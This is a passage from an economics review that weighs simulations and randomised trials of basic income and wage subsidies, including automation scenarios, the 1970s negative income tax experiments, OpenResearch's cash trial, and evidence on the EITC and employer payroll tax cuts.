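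The Luxembourg results are less reliable. Colombino and Islam suggest that the country spends so much on benefits that it can target them well, which would explain why the current system beats the best rule in both robot scenarios. But the companion study, using the same survey year and concern about inequality, found a different best rule, with a basic income of €747 and a tax rate of 28%. Average household income under the current system also rises by 26% in the Polarized Economy, far more than a 10% shift in the number of jobs would normally cause. The search may have settled near its starting point in one of the studies, or the model may fit such a small sample badly.

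### No earnings subsidy appeared

The formula could have produced a combined scheme of a basic income and an earnings subsidy, with a positive *τ*₀ and a *τ*₁ above 1. An extra euro of earnings would then raise a household's net income by more than a euro, as in the phase-in of the EITC. The highest value of *τ*₁ in any country or scenario is 0.92, in France's Polarized Economy, where a worker keeps 92 cents of the first euro. In the companion study, which also covers Spain and the United Kingdom, the highest value is 0.93, for France with no aversion to inequality.

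Colombino and Islam see this as evidence against policies such as the EITC. They also found that the best basic income is larger in countries where pay affects more people's decisions about whether to work. In Saez's theory, a strong response of this kind favours a subsidy. Colombino and Islam attribute their finding to basic income freeing people from benefits that disappear as soon as they earn. The comparison covers only six countries, each counted six times with different attitudes to inequality, so it is weak evidence against Saez.

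The search also could not cover every kind of subsidy. The formula depends on household income, not hours, so it cannot represent an hourly wage subsidy like Glasner and Ozimek's or a fixed bonus for having a job. An EITC would also be hard to fit, because the credit rises and falls within the first few thousand euros of monthly income, and the formula must use a single smooth curve for every income from zero to far above €10,000 a month. The result is evidence against a subsidy spread over a wide range of earnings, but narrower subsidies remain untested.

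This limit explains much of the difference between the two studies. The 2015 simulation compared combined schemes that Colombino had designed and that subsidised each person's wage, while the 2022 simulation could select only a curve based on the whole household's income. The studies also differ on taxes. The earlier Italian reforms raised tax rates to pay for large transfers, and people worked slightly less. The later rule for Italy flattens the tax schedule and pays a family of three about €540 a month, compared with an average of €814 per household for the 1998 basic income in the table. In today's labour market, it raises Italian employment from 79.6% to 82.2%. The first study is therefore better evidence on adding a subsidy to a basic income, and the second is better evidence on which taxes should pay for a basic income.

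### A job shortage that ends as a pay cut

In the Jobless Economy scenario, employment under current rules rises slightly in all four countries. Colombino and Islam let wages fall until everyone who wants a job can find one, so the lost jobs come back at lower pay. Average household income falls by between 3.1% and 4.4%. Despite its name, the scenario tests falling pay, not job loss. This makes it more relevant to low-paid work, but it is of little use for judging a basic income for people who cannot find a job at any wage.

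The size of the pay cut depends on how strongly employment responds to wages. Colombino and Islam assume that a 1% fall in wages creates 4% more jobs, so a cut of about 2.5% is enough to restore the lost tenth of jobs. Colombino wrote in 2015 that most long-run estimates of this increase were close to 1% or 0.5%. At those values, wages would have to fall by roughly 10% or 20%, and many more workers would need support.

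Assuming that robots take a fixed 10% of jobs leaves out how firms and customers react, which affects how many jobs are lost. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. Unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points when AI cost as much as a person, but by only 4.1 points when it cost 70% of the human wage, because cheaper AI led firms to expand and hire. The outcome depended mainly on how strongly customers responded to lower prices.

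In Colombino and Islam's model, robots also produce no extra output or profit for the government to tax. *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, from the Dublin research institute ESRI, includes changes in wages and capital income as well as lost jobs. Average household income still falls. Middle and higher earners lose most because their jobs are more exposed to AI, while the existing tax and benefit system absorbs most of the loss for poorer households. A subsidy for the lowest-paid would therefore not reach many of the people who lose income in this simulation.

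A government also cannot count on its revenue staying the same. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) simulates an American economy in which AI displaces 10% of workers and another in which it replaces all human labour, and finds federal revenue highly vulnerable. The loss depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also considers faster productivity growth and a larger share of income going to owners of capital, and recommends looking for policies that work under several combinations of these conditions.

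The age of the data is a problem mainly for the Italian study. Colombino argues that Italians' preferences and the basic structure of the tax system had changed little since 1998. But the survey predates the 2008 recession, and Colombino accepts that its poverty rates are lower than later ones. The choice between the measures of welfare would matter even more if there were more poor households.

### American and British simulations

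Recent simulations for the United States mostly follow people through their whole lives. Guner, Kaygusuz and Ventura (2023), in *Rethinking the Welfare State*, found that a basic income did not improve on existing American programmes, but that an equal payment per person combined with a proportional tax could. They call this combination a negative income tax. It does better because the tax distorts people's choices less, which leaves more money for the payments. This agrees with Colombino and Islam's results for France, Germany and Italy.

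Luduvice, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that a moderate basic income raised employment and output, while a generous one needed a large increase in the consumption tax and lowered both. People were still better off on average under either, and more so under the generous one.

*Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion under several ways of raising the money. Its model includes parents who invest in their children's skills. An earlier version of the study reports that older people gain from a basic income while younger people and future generations lose heavily, with a sizeable share of the harm coming from these links between generations. Colombino's simulations cannot measure such losses because they compare working-age households at one point in time. A subsidy that raised the return to work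 might avoid some of the losses, but a model would have to include both payments to show this.

*Short-term impacts of Universal Basic Income on population mental health inequalities* (Thomson, Kopasker and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the most generous basic income it simulated would practically end poverty in Britain but cut employment from 78.9% to 74.1%. Common mental disorders would become slightly more widespread, because the harm from leaving work would outweigh the benefit of extra income. A small basic income would have little effect on poverty, employment or mental health.

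*Mechanics of replacing benefits systems with a basic income*, an OECD microsimulation of several countries, also reports less favourable results than the Italian study. It found that a basic income would reach people whom existing benefits miss, but would be an expensive way to reduce poverty because so much of the money goes to people who are not poor. Italy's 1998 system paid the average household in Colombino's sample only €1,212 a year, so a basic income there replaced very little. Where benefits are generous and well targeted, the same payment replaces more existing support, and there is less poverty left for it to reduce.

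The British and Italian forecasts differ most on how many people would stop working. Colombino inferred this from the hours Italians chose under an older tax system, when none of them received a basic income. Wossnig assumed a small response, based on an American trial that gave people cash. The case for adding a wage subsidy depends on which forecast is right, because a subsidy would restore little work if few people stopped working.

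## Trials of unconditional cash and their effect on work

Researchers can test whether people stop working when they receive a basic income by paying cash to a randomly chosen group and comparing its work with that of people who get little or nothing. In the most detailed American trial, recipients' households earned about 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received. Several other trials found no change in employment, but some were too small to detect a change of that size, and one did not raise its recipients' income while they were out of work.

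### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1982 the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax. Their samples totaled more than 8,500 families, most on low incomes (Munnell, *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*). Each experiment compared families who received the payments with similar families who did not. The table gives the guarantee as a percentage of the poverty line, and the tax rate at which the government withdrew it.

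| Experiment | Families | Guarantee | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–1972 | 1,216 | 50% to 125% | 30% to 70% |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–1973 | 809 | 50% to 100% | 30% to 70% |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–1974 | 1,780 | 77% or 101% | 40% or 60% |
| Seattle and Denver, 1971–1982 | 4,800 | 92% to 135% | 50% or 70% |

The economist Gary Burtless averaged the results in 1986. Husbands who received the payments worked 119 fewer hours a year than husbands in the comparison groups, or about three weeks of full-time work. Wives worked 93 fewer hours and single mothers 133 fewer. For wives and single mothers, these were larger cuts in percentage terms because they worked fewer hours to begin with. *The negative income tax* (1981), a summary published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the reduction at 1% to 8% for husbands, 12% to 28% for single mothers,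 and almost nothing to 55% for wives, though the highest figure may be a statistical fluke. In Seattle and Denver, according to *Income Maintenance Experiments*, married men who received the payments were also five percentage points more likely to go the whole year without working.

The experiments had serious flaws. Families reported their own earnings, and at a 50% tax rate a family that hid $1,000 of pay received $500 more in payments. Part of the apparent fall in work may therefore have come from families underreporting their earnings.

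Many families also dropped out. *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) shows that the New Jersey sample shrank from 1,216 families to 983, a loss of 19%, and the rural one from 809 to 729. This can distort the comparison, because families received less money as their earnings rose and so had little reason to keep filling in forms. If such families left the payment group faster than the comparison group, those who remained would seem to work less even if nobody had changed their hours. Price and Song (2018) and Riddell and Riddell (2024) later re-analysed the experiments and concluded that random assignment had also failed for some groups in Gary and Seattle.

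### Cash with and without a tax on earnings

Even a perfectly run negative income tax experiment measures two effects together: the effect of having more money, called the income effect, and the effect of keeping less of each dollar earned. Suppose a single mother earns $12,000 a year, and the scheme guarantees her $10,000 and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar she earns. She receives $4,000, for a total of $16,000. If she quits her job, the payment rises to $10,000, so she loses only $6,000. If a trial instead gave her $4,000 whatever she earned, she would have the same $16,000 while working but would lose the full $12,000 by quitting.

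Most recent trials pay a fixed sum and do not change taxes, so they isolate the income effect and their results are easier to interpret. But the older experiments were closer to a national scheme in one respect, because a government would have to tax earnings to fund a basic income.

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The non-profit research group OpenResearch organised the most informative cash-only trial, in Texas and Illinois. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last updated January 2026) reports its effects on work. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and had household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. Their average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised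 it by 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job.

The trial tried to keep taxes and other benefits from affecting the comparison. The payments counted as gifts, so recipients owed no tax on them. Illinois passed a law to stop them from reducing other benefits, while Texas protected only some benefits. The trial excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing, who might have lost that support. It also avoided the dropout that was the worst problem in the 1970s trials, as 96% of participants answered the main survey 30 months after the payments began. Many also let the researchers see their official earnings records.

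| Outcome | Difference from the $50 group |
|---|---|
| Share with a job | −4.1 percentage points |
| Participant's hours per week | −1.3 |
| Participant's and partner's hours per week | −2.5 |
| Participant's yearly income, without the payments | −$1,800 |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | −$3,200 |

Recipients got $11,400 a year more in cash than the comparison group. For each extra dollar, their own income, not counting the cash, was about 16 cents lower, and their household's was about 28 cents lower. Pay was rising quickly for low-paid workers in these years, so recipients' income fell relative to the comparison group's but may not have fallen in absolute terms.

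The estimated effect on employment is 2.3 points in the surveys, 6.6 points in the official records and 4.1 points when the two sources are combined. The records omit gig and contract work, but recipients did not move into such work, so this explains little of the difference. The fall in wages, which makes up most of the $1,800, is about $1,600, with a margin of error of nearly $1,800 in either direction, so zero is just within the margin. Vivalt and colleagues scaled down the household figure from the $4,300 fall that participants reported, because answers to a similar question about participants' own income had also overstated the fall.

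Partners may have responded more strongly than the table suggests. Averaged across all participants, partners' hours fell by about 1.2 a week, but only a third of participants lived with a partner at the start. If that share stayed the same, partners' hours fell by more than three a week on average. Measuring only the recipient's hours would have missed nearly half of the household's response. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the result is not statistically significant after their strictest correction.

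Most of the reduction came from people who had no job, rather than from shorter hours or fewer second jobs. This fits a labour market in which employers set the hours, since 44% of those with jobs at the start wanted to work more or less than they did. The gap between the groups widened during the trial, then appeared to narrow near the end, when recipients searched harder for work. After the payments stopped, it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. In *Design for “The Causal Effects of Sustained Unconditional Cash Transfers”*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues plan to use surveys and records up to March 2026 to see whether the effects faded or lasted.

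The response also varied between groups. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues report larger reductions in income among people above the poverty line and those without children, and larger reductions in work among participants in their twenties. The effects were stronger in Texas than in Illinois. Living costs were lower in Texas, so $1,000 bought more, and jobs were growing faster, so leaving one was less risky. The researchers did not plan the comparisons by state or by children in advance, and they cannot tell which differences between the states mattered.

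### What recipients did with the time

Participants used a phone app to record whole days in 15-minute blocks. Recipients worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week and spent most of that time on leisure, travel other than commuting, and miscellaneous activities. They spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills, and the trial was large enough to rule out even small increases. The childcare result weakens Dur and Schöttner's argument that a basic income would lead people to spend more time helping others, at least as it applies to parents caring for their children.

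Supporters of cash payments also expect people to wait for a better job instead of taking the first one. The payments lengthened the average period without a job by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months in the comparison group. Recipients were more likely to look for work, but over three months they sent about 0.8 fewer applications than the comparison group's average of 5.5.

The longer search did not lead to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues combined 35 measures of job quality, including pay, training, stability and treatment by supervisors, and found no improvement. The average hourly wage was 11 cents lower among recipients, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 60 cents. The lowest wage recipients said they would accept did not change significantly either, whereas in Korinek and Juelfs's example an extra $5,000 a year was enough to double it.

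Economists who forecast the trial's results did not expect this pattern. At the end of the trial, recipients were 7 percentage points more likely to be looking for work, whereas the median forecast from a group affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research was that they would be 2.8 points less likely. The group's median forecast for hourly pay was a rise of $1.

CBPP, an American think tank that favours stronger income support, interprets the results more hopefully in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*. It emphasises that young adults moved from work to education and that people may have taken longer between jobs to find suitable ones. The evidence for this is weak. Younger recipients seemed to study more, but the increase was not statistically significant, and there was no clear effect on education for the whole group. Recipients also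 became more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did.

A recipient who leaves an exhausting job may be better off even without gaining a new qualification. Recipients reported greater life satisfaction in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. They spent more on almost everything and saved little.

### Smaller American trials

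OpenResearch's result looks more negative than those of many other American trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that used random assignment and published results on employment, the share of people with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points on average.

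Only four of those 30 trials had at least 500 recipients. Suppose a trial has 100 recipients and a comparison group of 100, and about 60% of each group would normally have a job. Chance alone could then easily produce a gap of 13 points in either direction, so the trial could not detect a fall of four. Many pilots also ran during the pandemic, when employment was changing for other reasons. Vivalt and colleagues summarise four larger American studies:

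| Study | Recipients | Comparison group | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | 730 | $400 a month for nine months | No significant change in employment or hours |
| Baby's First Years, four cities | 400 new mothers | 600, on $20 a month | $333 a month for six years | No significant change in employment |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 households | 1,402 households | $450 a month on average for two years | Moderate fall in other income |
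| One-off payments | 2,073 | 3,170 | $500 or $2,000 once | Slightly lower earnings, no change in employment |

These results are more consistent with OpenResearch's than they seem. All four studies paid much less in total per person, so the effects should have been smaller and harder to detect. In Baby's First Years, estimates of the effect on mothers' employment ranged from a fall of 5.6 percentage points to a rise of 2.9, which includes the 4.1-point fall OpenResearch found in Texas and Illinois.

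### Finland, Germany and Kenya

In a 2017–2018 experiment, Finland's government paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly selected people who had been receiving minimum unemployment benefits, and compared them with others on the same benefits. The payment was as large as the benefit it replaced, so people without work were no richer. But they could keep the money if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one to qualify. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing welfare traps*, calculate that letting people keep the payment cut the participation tax rate on a full-time job by 23 percentage points. For a job paying €2,000 a month, that adds €460 a month to the reward for working.

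In the first year of Finland's basic income experiment, the number of days that recipients worked did not change significantly, and they continued to use employment services at a high rate. This should ease fears that people will stop looking for work once nobody checks, but it also weakens the argument that people stay unemployed because they would lose benefits by taking a job. Recipients kept €560 a month after finding a job, which is much like receiving a wage subsidy, yet it drew few people into work. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment* points out that the improvement in incentives was larger than any realistic national policy could offer. People who have been out of work for a long time may lack skills, good health or local vacancies, which a higher reward does not provide.

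In Germany, the association Mein Grundeinkommen raised money from about 140,000 private donors to pay people €1,200 a month for three years, from June 2021 to May 2024. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* lists 122 recipients. The published comparison covers 107 of them and 1,580 people who received nothing, according to Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working*. Participants all lived alone. They were aged 21 to 40 and had monthly incomes between €1,100 and €2,600, according to The Brussels Times' *Those receiving basic income do not work less*. Most people in both groups worked, averaging about 40 hours a week.

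*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on employment and a small increase in training or education in a German trial with 107 recipients. Some recipients seem to have moved to part-time work, but the change was not statistically significant. One of the researchers, Kasy, had earlier argued for a basic income over the EITC. The trial was too small to show that people with a basic income don't work less, although news reports presented it as proof of this. If 90% of people in both groups would normally have a job, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with a fall in employment as large as OpenResearch's.

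Kenya has the longest of these trials. The charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Another 80 villages received the same amount for two years, 71 received a similar total as a lump sum, and 100 received nothing. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues reported in 2023 that after about two years people worked no less overall, but had moved from paid jobs into their own small businesses. Cash can create work in a village where people lack the money to buy stock or tools, but it is less likely to do so in Dallas or Berlin. Other evidence from poorer countries is mixed. Vivalt and colleagues cite a review of seven government cash programmes that found no systematic effect on work, but also a South African study in which working-age adults worked much less when a relative began to receive a pension.

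### When everyone receives the money

The Kenyan trial has another advantage over the American and German ones. It pays everyone in a village, so it also shows how the extra spending affects local shops. Alaska offers a similar test in a rich country. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. The share of people with a job did not change, and the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

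Alaskans may be just as inclined to take time off as people in Texas, with higher local spending offsetting the effect on employment. When a whole population receives money, it spends more, and local businesses need more staff. Suppose 100,000 people receive $1,600 each, $160 million in total. If they respond as OpenResearch's participants did, they offer $26 million less work. But if they spend 40% of the money on local services, and those businesses spend half of that revenue on wages, employers want $32 million more work. Employment could then rise even though each recipient would rather work less. Jones and Marinescu found some support for this, because employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. A trial with 1,000 recipients spread over 19 counties creates almost no extra demand, so it measures only people's willingness to work.

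A national basic income would probably create less demand than Alaska's dividend. The dividend is funded by oil revenue, which comes largely from outside the local economy, while a tax takes money from people who would have spent some of it. Demand would increase only to the extent that recipients spend more of each dollar than taxpayers do. The dividend is also small, about an eighth of a $12,000 basic income. If each dollar received reduced earnings by 16 cents, the dividend would lower yearly earnings by only about $260 per person, which is hard to see in a state's employment figures.

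### Lottery winners and a common scale

Lottery prizes can be far larger than Alaska's dividend, and winners keep the money for good, but winners are hard to compare with people who receive a monthly payment. Suppose a woman wins $100,000 and then earns $2,000 a year less. Her annual earnings have fallen by 2 cents for each dollar she won. But if she spends only $5,000 of the prize a year to make it last, they have fallen by 40 cents for each dollar she spends.

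Vivalt and colleagues compare two lottery studies and two monthly payments on one scale under both assumptions. The table gives the fall in a person's yearly earnings for every $1,000 the person is assumed to spend that year. It divides each payment among the adults in the household, so OpenResearch's figure is higher than $160.

| | If people spend the money as it arrives | If they spread it over their lives |
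|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | $270 | $2,630 |
| Baby's First Years | $250 | $1,920 |
| American lottery winners | $20 | $430 |
| Swedish lottery winners | $10 | $270 |

OpenResearch's participants spent nearly all of the money as it came, and people would not give up $2,630 of earnings for $1,000. Large prizes are different, because few winners spend everything in a year. The most plausible figures, which run from $250 to $430, are therefore those in the first column for monthly payments and in the second for lotteries. Germany may not be far below this range. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the shift to part-time work would cost the government about 7.5% of the payment in lost revenue. If the state normally takes 45 cents of each extra euro earned, that implies about €170 less in earnings per €1,000, though their estimate could be due to chance.

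The remaining differences have several likely causes. Lottery winners with higher incomes cut back on work more than those with lower incomes, and American lottery players are better off than OpenResearch's participants. The German recipients lived alone, so no partner could also work less, and most had full-time jobs. The Finnish trial and the negative income tax experiments cannot be compared on the same scale. Finland's payment added nothing to the income of people who stayed unemployed, and payments in the negative income tax experiments depended on how much people worked.

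### Taxes, time limits and automation

None of these trials included the taxes that would pay for a national scheme or combined the cash with a wage subsidy. A rough calculation of how much these omissions could matter uses OpenResearch's figure of 16 cents per dollar for the effect of the cash. For the effect of taxes and subsidies, it uses the elasticity of 0.2 that Green cites for married women who work few hours.

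| Change in yearly earnings, before tax and subsidy | $12,000 basic income | $6,000 and 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Worker on $8 an hour: effect of the cash | −$1,920 | −$960 |
| Worker on $8 an hour: effect of changed hourly pay | −$960 | +$580 |
| Worker on $20 an hour: effect of the cash | −$1,920 | −$960 |
| Worker on $20 an hour: effect of changed hourly pay | −$2,400 | −$1,240 |

A trial that pays $12,000 without the 30% tax would leave out a third of the $8 worker's response and more than half of the $20 worker's. Under the combined scheme, the $8 worker takes home $9.46 an hour after tax, which offsets about 60% of the effect of the cash. The $20 worker gets no subsidy and pays more tax, so the effect of the tax adds to that of the cash. For people who already work long hours, the elasticity is close to zero, so the cash would account for nearly the whole response. The subsidy would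 then restore very little work among full-time workers and would have to raise employment mainly by drawing in people without jobs.

The time limits could bias the results in either direction. Someone who knows that the payments will end after three years may keep a job that would be hard to get back, a worry that a permanent basic income would remove. In the 1970s experiments, the higher tax on earnings was usually temporary too, which gave people a reason to take time off during the trial and work more later. A permanent scheme would not give them that reason. It might also change what people regard as normal, such as how long a parent stays at home, which a trial that pays a few people in each town cannot reproduce.

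No trial took place in a labour market that automation had transformed. OpenResearch made its payments while employers were competing for low-paid staff, so recipients who quit could expect to find another job. If vacancies became scarce, people might keep the jobs they had, and the fall in employment could be smaller than 4.1 points. Lower wages would have the opposite effect, because the cash would replace more of the pay lost by quitting. A payment of $12,000 a year replaces half the earnings of a full-time worker on $12 an hour, who makes $24,000, but three-quarters if the wage drops to $8 and earnings to $16,000.

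## Trials and natural experiments with wage subsidies

To offset the effect of a basic income on work, a wage subsidy would mainly have to bring people without jobs into work. Economists have tested whether subsidies do this in a handful of randomised trials and many natural experiments, in which a new law subsidises one group but not a similar one. The largest subsidies moved many people into full-time jobs while the payments lasted, but smaller ones often had effects that are hard to distinguish from zero.

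### The Earned Income Tax Credit and single mothers

The EITC pays parents far more than childless adults, so economists usually compare single mothers with single women without children. If mothers' employment rises faster after Congress makes the credit more generous, the difference may be the credit's effect. Nada Eissa and Jeffrey Liebman used this method in 1996 to study the 1986 tax reform, and found that single mothers' labour force participation rose by up to 2.8 percentage points relative to childless women. In 2001 Bruce Meyer and Dan Rosenbaum attributed about 60% of the relative rise in single mothers' employment between 1984 and 1996 to the EITC and other tax changes.

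Results like these persuaded many economists that pay strongly affects whether people work, at least in some groups. A 2013 review by Raj Chetty and colleagues put the elasticity at 0.25, half the value Saez had thought plausible. At that elasticity, if work paid 10% more relative to not working, 2.5% more people would work.

Kleven (2024), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, disputes the evidence that the EITC raises employment. The federal government introduced the credit in 1975 and expanded it in 1986, 1990, 1993 and 2009, and 29 states had added their own supplements by 2019 (Princeton SPIA, 2019). Kleven ran about 500 event studies, which track employment before and after these reforms, and the estimates fell evenly on either side of zero. Only the 1993 expansion coincided with a large rise in single mothers' employment.

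The effect of the 1993 expansion is hard to isolate because other things changed for single mothers at the same time. States began to impose work requirements and time limits on cash welfare, Congress made such limits national in 1996, and unemployment fell from about 7% in 1993 to 4% in 2000. Childless women rarely received cash welfare, so comparing mothers with them cannot separate the effect of the credit from that of welfare reform. Kleven found that the employment gains tracked exposure to welfare reform and the business cycle, and that single mothers who could get the credit but were not exposed to welfare reform did not respond.

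Some of the findings of no employment effect are weak evidence, because many state supplements to the federal credit are small. If a state added 10% to the federal credit under the 2017 schedule, a single mother with two children earning $14,040 would get $562 more a year, which raises her gain from working by about 3%. With an elasticity of 0.25, employment would rise by 0.7%, or half a percentage point if 70% of these mothers normally worked. Few studies of a single state could detect an increase that small.

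Other economists have defended the older view. Jacob Bastian estimated in 2020 that the introduction of the credit raised mothers' employment by 6%, or about a million women. This is a surprisingly large response to a payment of at most $400 a year, at a time when more mothers were taking jobs anyway. Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach and Michael Strain reexamined the federal expansions in 2021 and concluded that the credit does bring single mothers into work. The results depend heavily on how each study adjusts for the state of the economy and for differences between women with and without children, and Kleven objects that they change too easily with such choices. A small positive effect on single mothers' employment seems most likely, but the evidence does not rule out an effect near zero.

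A small employment response would weaken the argument that a wage subsidy draws people into work, but the subsidy would still raise the incomes of low-paid workers. In Saez's formula, a smaller response even justifies a larger subsidy if those workers have a weight above 1.

### Earnings supplements offered at random

Glasner and Ozimek accept that the EITC has little effect on whether people without children work. MDRC, an American research organisation, tested a larger payment for this group in a trial called Paycheck Plus. It recruited about 6,000 single adults without dependent children in New York and about 4,000 in Atlanta, and offered a randomly chosen half up to $2,000 a year for three years, at a time when the federal credit for this group was worth at most about $500.

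The offer of Paycheck Plus raised employment by around two percentage points in New York but had no clear effect in Atlanta. Incomes rose in both cities, though many people who qualified never claimed the money. Like the EITC, Paycheck Plus was paid after people filed their tax returns, so the trials did not test whether a subsidy in every paycheck would do better. The subsidy was also small, since $2,000 a year is $1 an hour for a full-time worker earning $8 an hour, compared with $6.40 under Glasner and Ozimek's proposal.

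Canada tested a subsidy much closer to that size in the 1990s. The Self-Sufficiency Project took single parents in British Columbia and New Brunswick who had received social assistance for at least a year and offered a random half of them an earnings supplement for up to three years. To get it, they had to leave social assistance and find work of at least 30 hours a week within 12 months. The supplement was half the difference between their earnings and a benchmark, which started at C$37,000 a year in British Columbia. A parent there who worked 35 hours a week at $7 an hour earned $12,740 a year and received another $12,130, or about $6.66 per hour worked.

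Early in the second year, about 29% of parents with the offer worked full time, roughly twice the share in the comparison group. David Card and Dean Hyslop showed in 2005 that the effect on social assistance peaked 15 months after the offer and then faded fairly quickly. They attributed about half of the peak to the deadline, because a parent who missed it lost the chance of three years of payments. Parents in the comparison group also found jobs over time, so the gap narrowed while many parents were still receiving supplements. The extra work experience did not raise wages in the long run.

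A permanent subsidy would have no deadline, so it would lose the part of the effect that came from people hurrying to meet one. It would also keep paying people who stayed in work after the third year. The trial supports the claim that a large supplement can bring people into full-time jobs, but not that a few years of it will lead them to earn more once it ends.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, cite evaluations which found that the supplement paid for itself, because Canadian governments collected more tax and spent less on assistance. But those evaluations counted only the people in the trial. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith modelled the effects of offering the supplement to every eligible parent, including the effects on other job seekers and on wages. In their model, the costs exceeded the benefits.

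### Subsidies to employers

The official count of subsidised jobs overstates how many jobs an employer subsidy adds, for two reasons. A firm may collect the money for someone it would have employed anyway, which economists call deadweight. It may also hire a subsidised worker in place of an unsubsidised one, which is called displacement. Suppose a government pays $3,000 a year for each of 100 workers. If 90 of them would have had their jobs anyway and another four took jobs that someone else would have got, the scheme adds six jobs for $300,000 a year, or $50,000 per job rather than $3,000.

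Deadweight matters less if the purpose is to raise low pay, because the 90 existing workers are then people the subsidy is supposed to help. It helps them only if the money reaches them instead of staying with the firm as profit.

Sweden provides the largest test. From 2007 the government cut employers' payroll tax on young workers in two steps, from 31.4% of the wage to 15.5%, then raised it in 2015 and 2016. In 2019 Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim estimated that the cut raised youth employment by two to three percentage points.

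In a simplified version of the Swedish case, 600 of 1,000 young people have jobs, each paying $20,000 a year. The tax cut is worth 15.9% of the wage, or $3,180 per job. If employment rises by 2.5 percentage points, 625 people have jobs and the government gives up about $1.99 million. Only 25 of the jobs are new, so each new job costs $79,500, about four times the wage. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz, who found a smaller effect on employment, also estimated that each added job cost more than four times as much as hiring a worker at the average wage. The government recovers some of this when the new employees pay tax and stop claiming benefits.

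In a later study of the Swedish tax cut, Saez, Schoefer and Seim found that the employment effect roughly doubled in the longer run and lasted after the government restored the tax. Firms with many young employees also bought more equipment after the cut, so they expanded by using more labour and more machines. The automation models describe a different response, in which a subsidy affects whether a firm uses a person or a machine for a fixed amount of work.

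Employer subsidies have had very different results elsewhere:

| Scheme | Who qualified | Subsidy | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, from 2007 | Workers up to about 26 | Payroll tax halved | Employment up 2 to 3 points |
| Finland, 2006–2010 | Full-time workers over 54 on €900 to €2,000 a month | Up to 16% of pay | No effect on employment, more full-time work |
| France, 2009 | New low-wage hires in firms with fewer than 10 staff | Relief from employer contributions | Clear rise in employment |
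| Dayton, Ohio, 1980–1981 | Disadvantaged job seekers with vouchers | Half of first-year wages, up to $3,000 | 13% found jobs, against 21% without vouchers |

The Finnish scheme most resembles a subsidy for low pay, because it depended on the monthly wage. Kristiina Huttunen, Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo found in 2013 that it did not change the employment rate of older workers, but that more part-timers moved into full-time jobs. That shift probably occurred because only full-time jobs qualified. The workers were also near retirement, when employers have little reason to train new hires and many people can rely on a pension.

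Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon studied payroll tax relief that France introduced in the 2009 recession. They concluded in 2019 that it worked because employers had not expected it, it was temporary, and it covered jobs near the minimum wage, where pay could not rise or fall much in response. They estimated that a permanent version with flexible wages would cost far more for each job created. France has also had permanent payroll tax cuts for low-wage workers since the 1990s. Bruno Crépon and Rozenn Desplatz compared firms that gained a lot from the early cuts with firms that gained little, and estimated in 2001 that the cuts had created or saved about 460,000 jobs. Part of that figure may be displacement, because firms that gained more could take business from the others.

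Such shifts are hard to see in an ordinary trial. Crépon and others later measured them directly in a French trial of job-search help, in which they varied the share of young job seekers helped in each area. Those who got help found jobs sooner, but those who didn't did worse in areas where many of their competitors had it, mainly when jobs were scarce. A wage subsidy can create jobs as well as help some people get hired ahead of others, so it need not have the same effect. But if automation cut the number of openings and wages did not adjust, more of the subsidised workers' gains would come at the expense of others.

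The terms of American hiring credits affect how much money goes to jobs that firms would have created anyway. The New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977 and 1978 reduced this spending by paying only for employment growth above 2% a year. Jeffrey Perloff and Michael Wachter found that firms which knew about the credit grew about 3% more than other firms. But growing firms had the most reason to learn about it, so some of that difference would have arisen without the credit.

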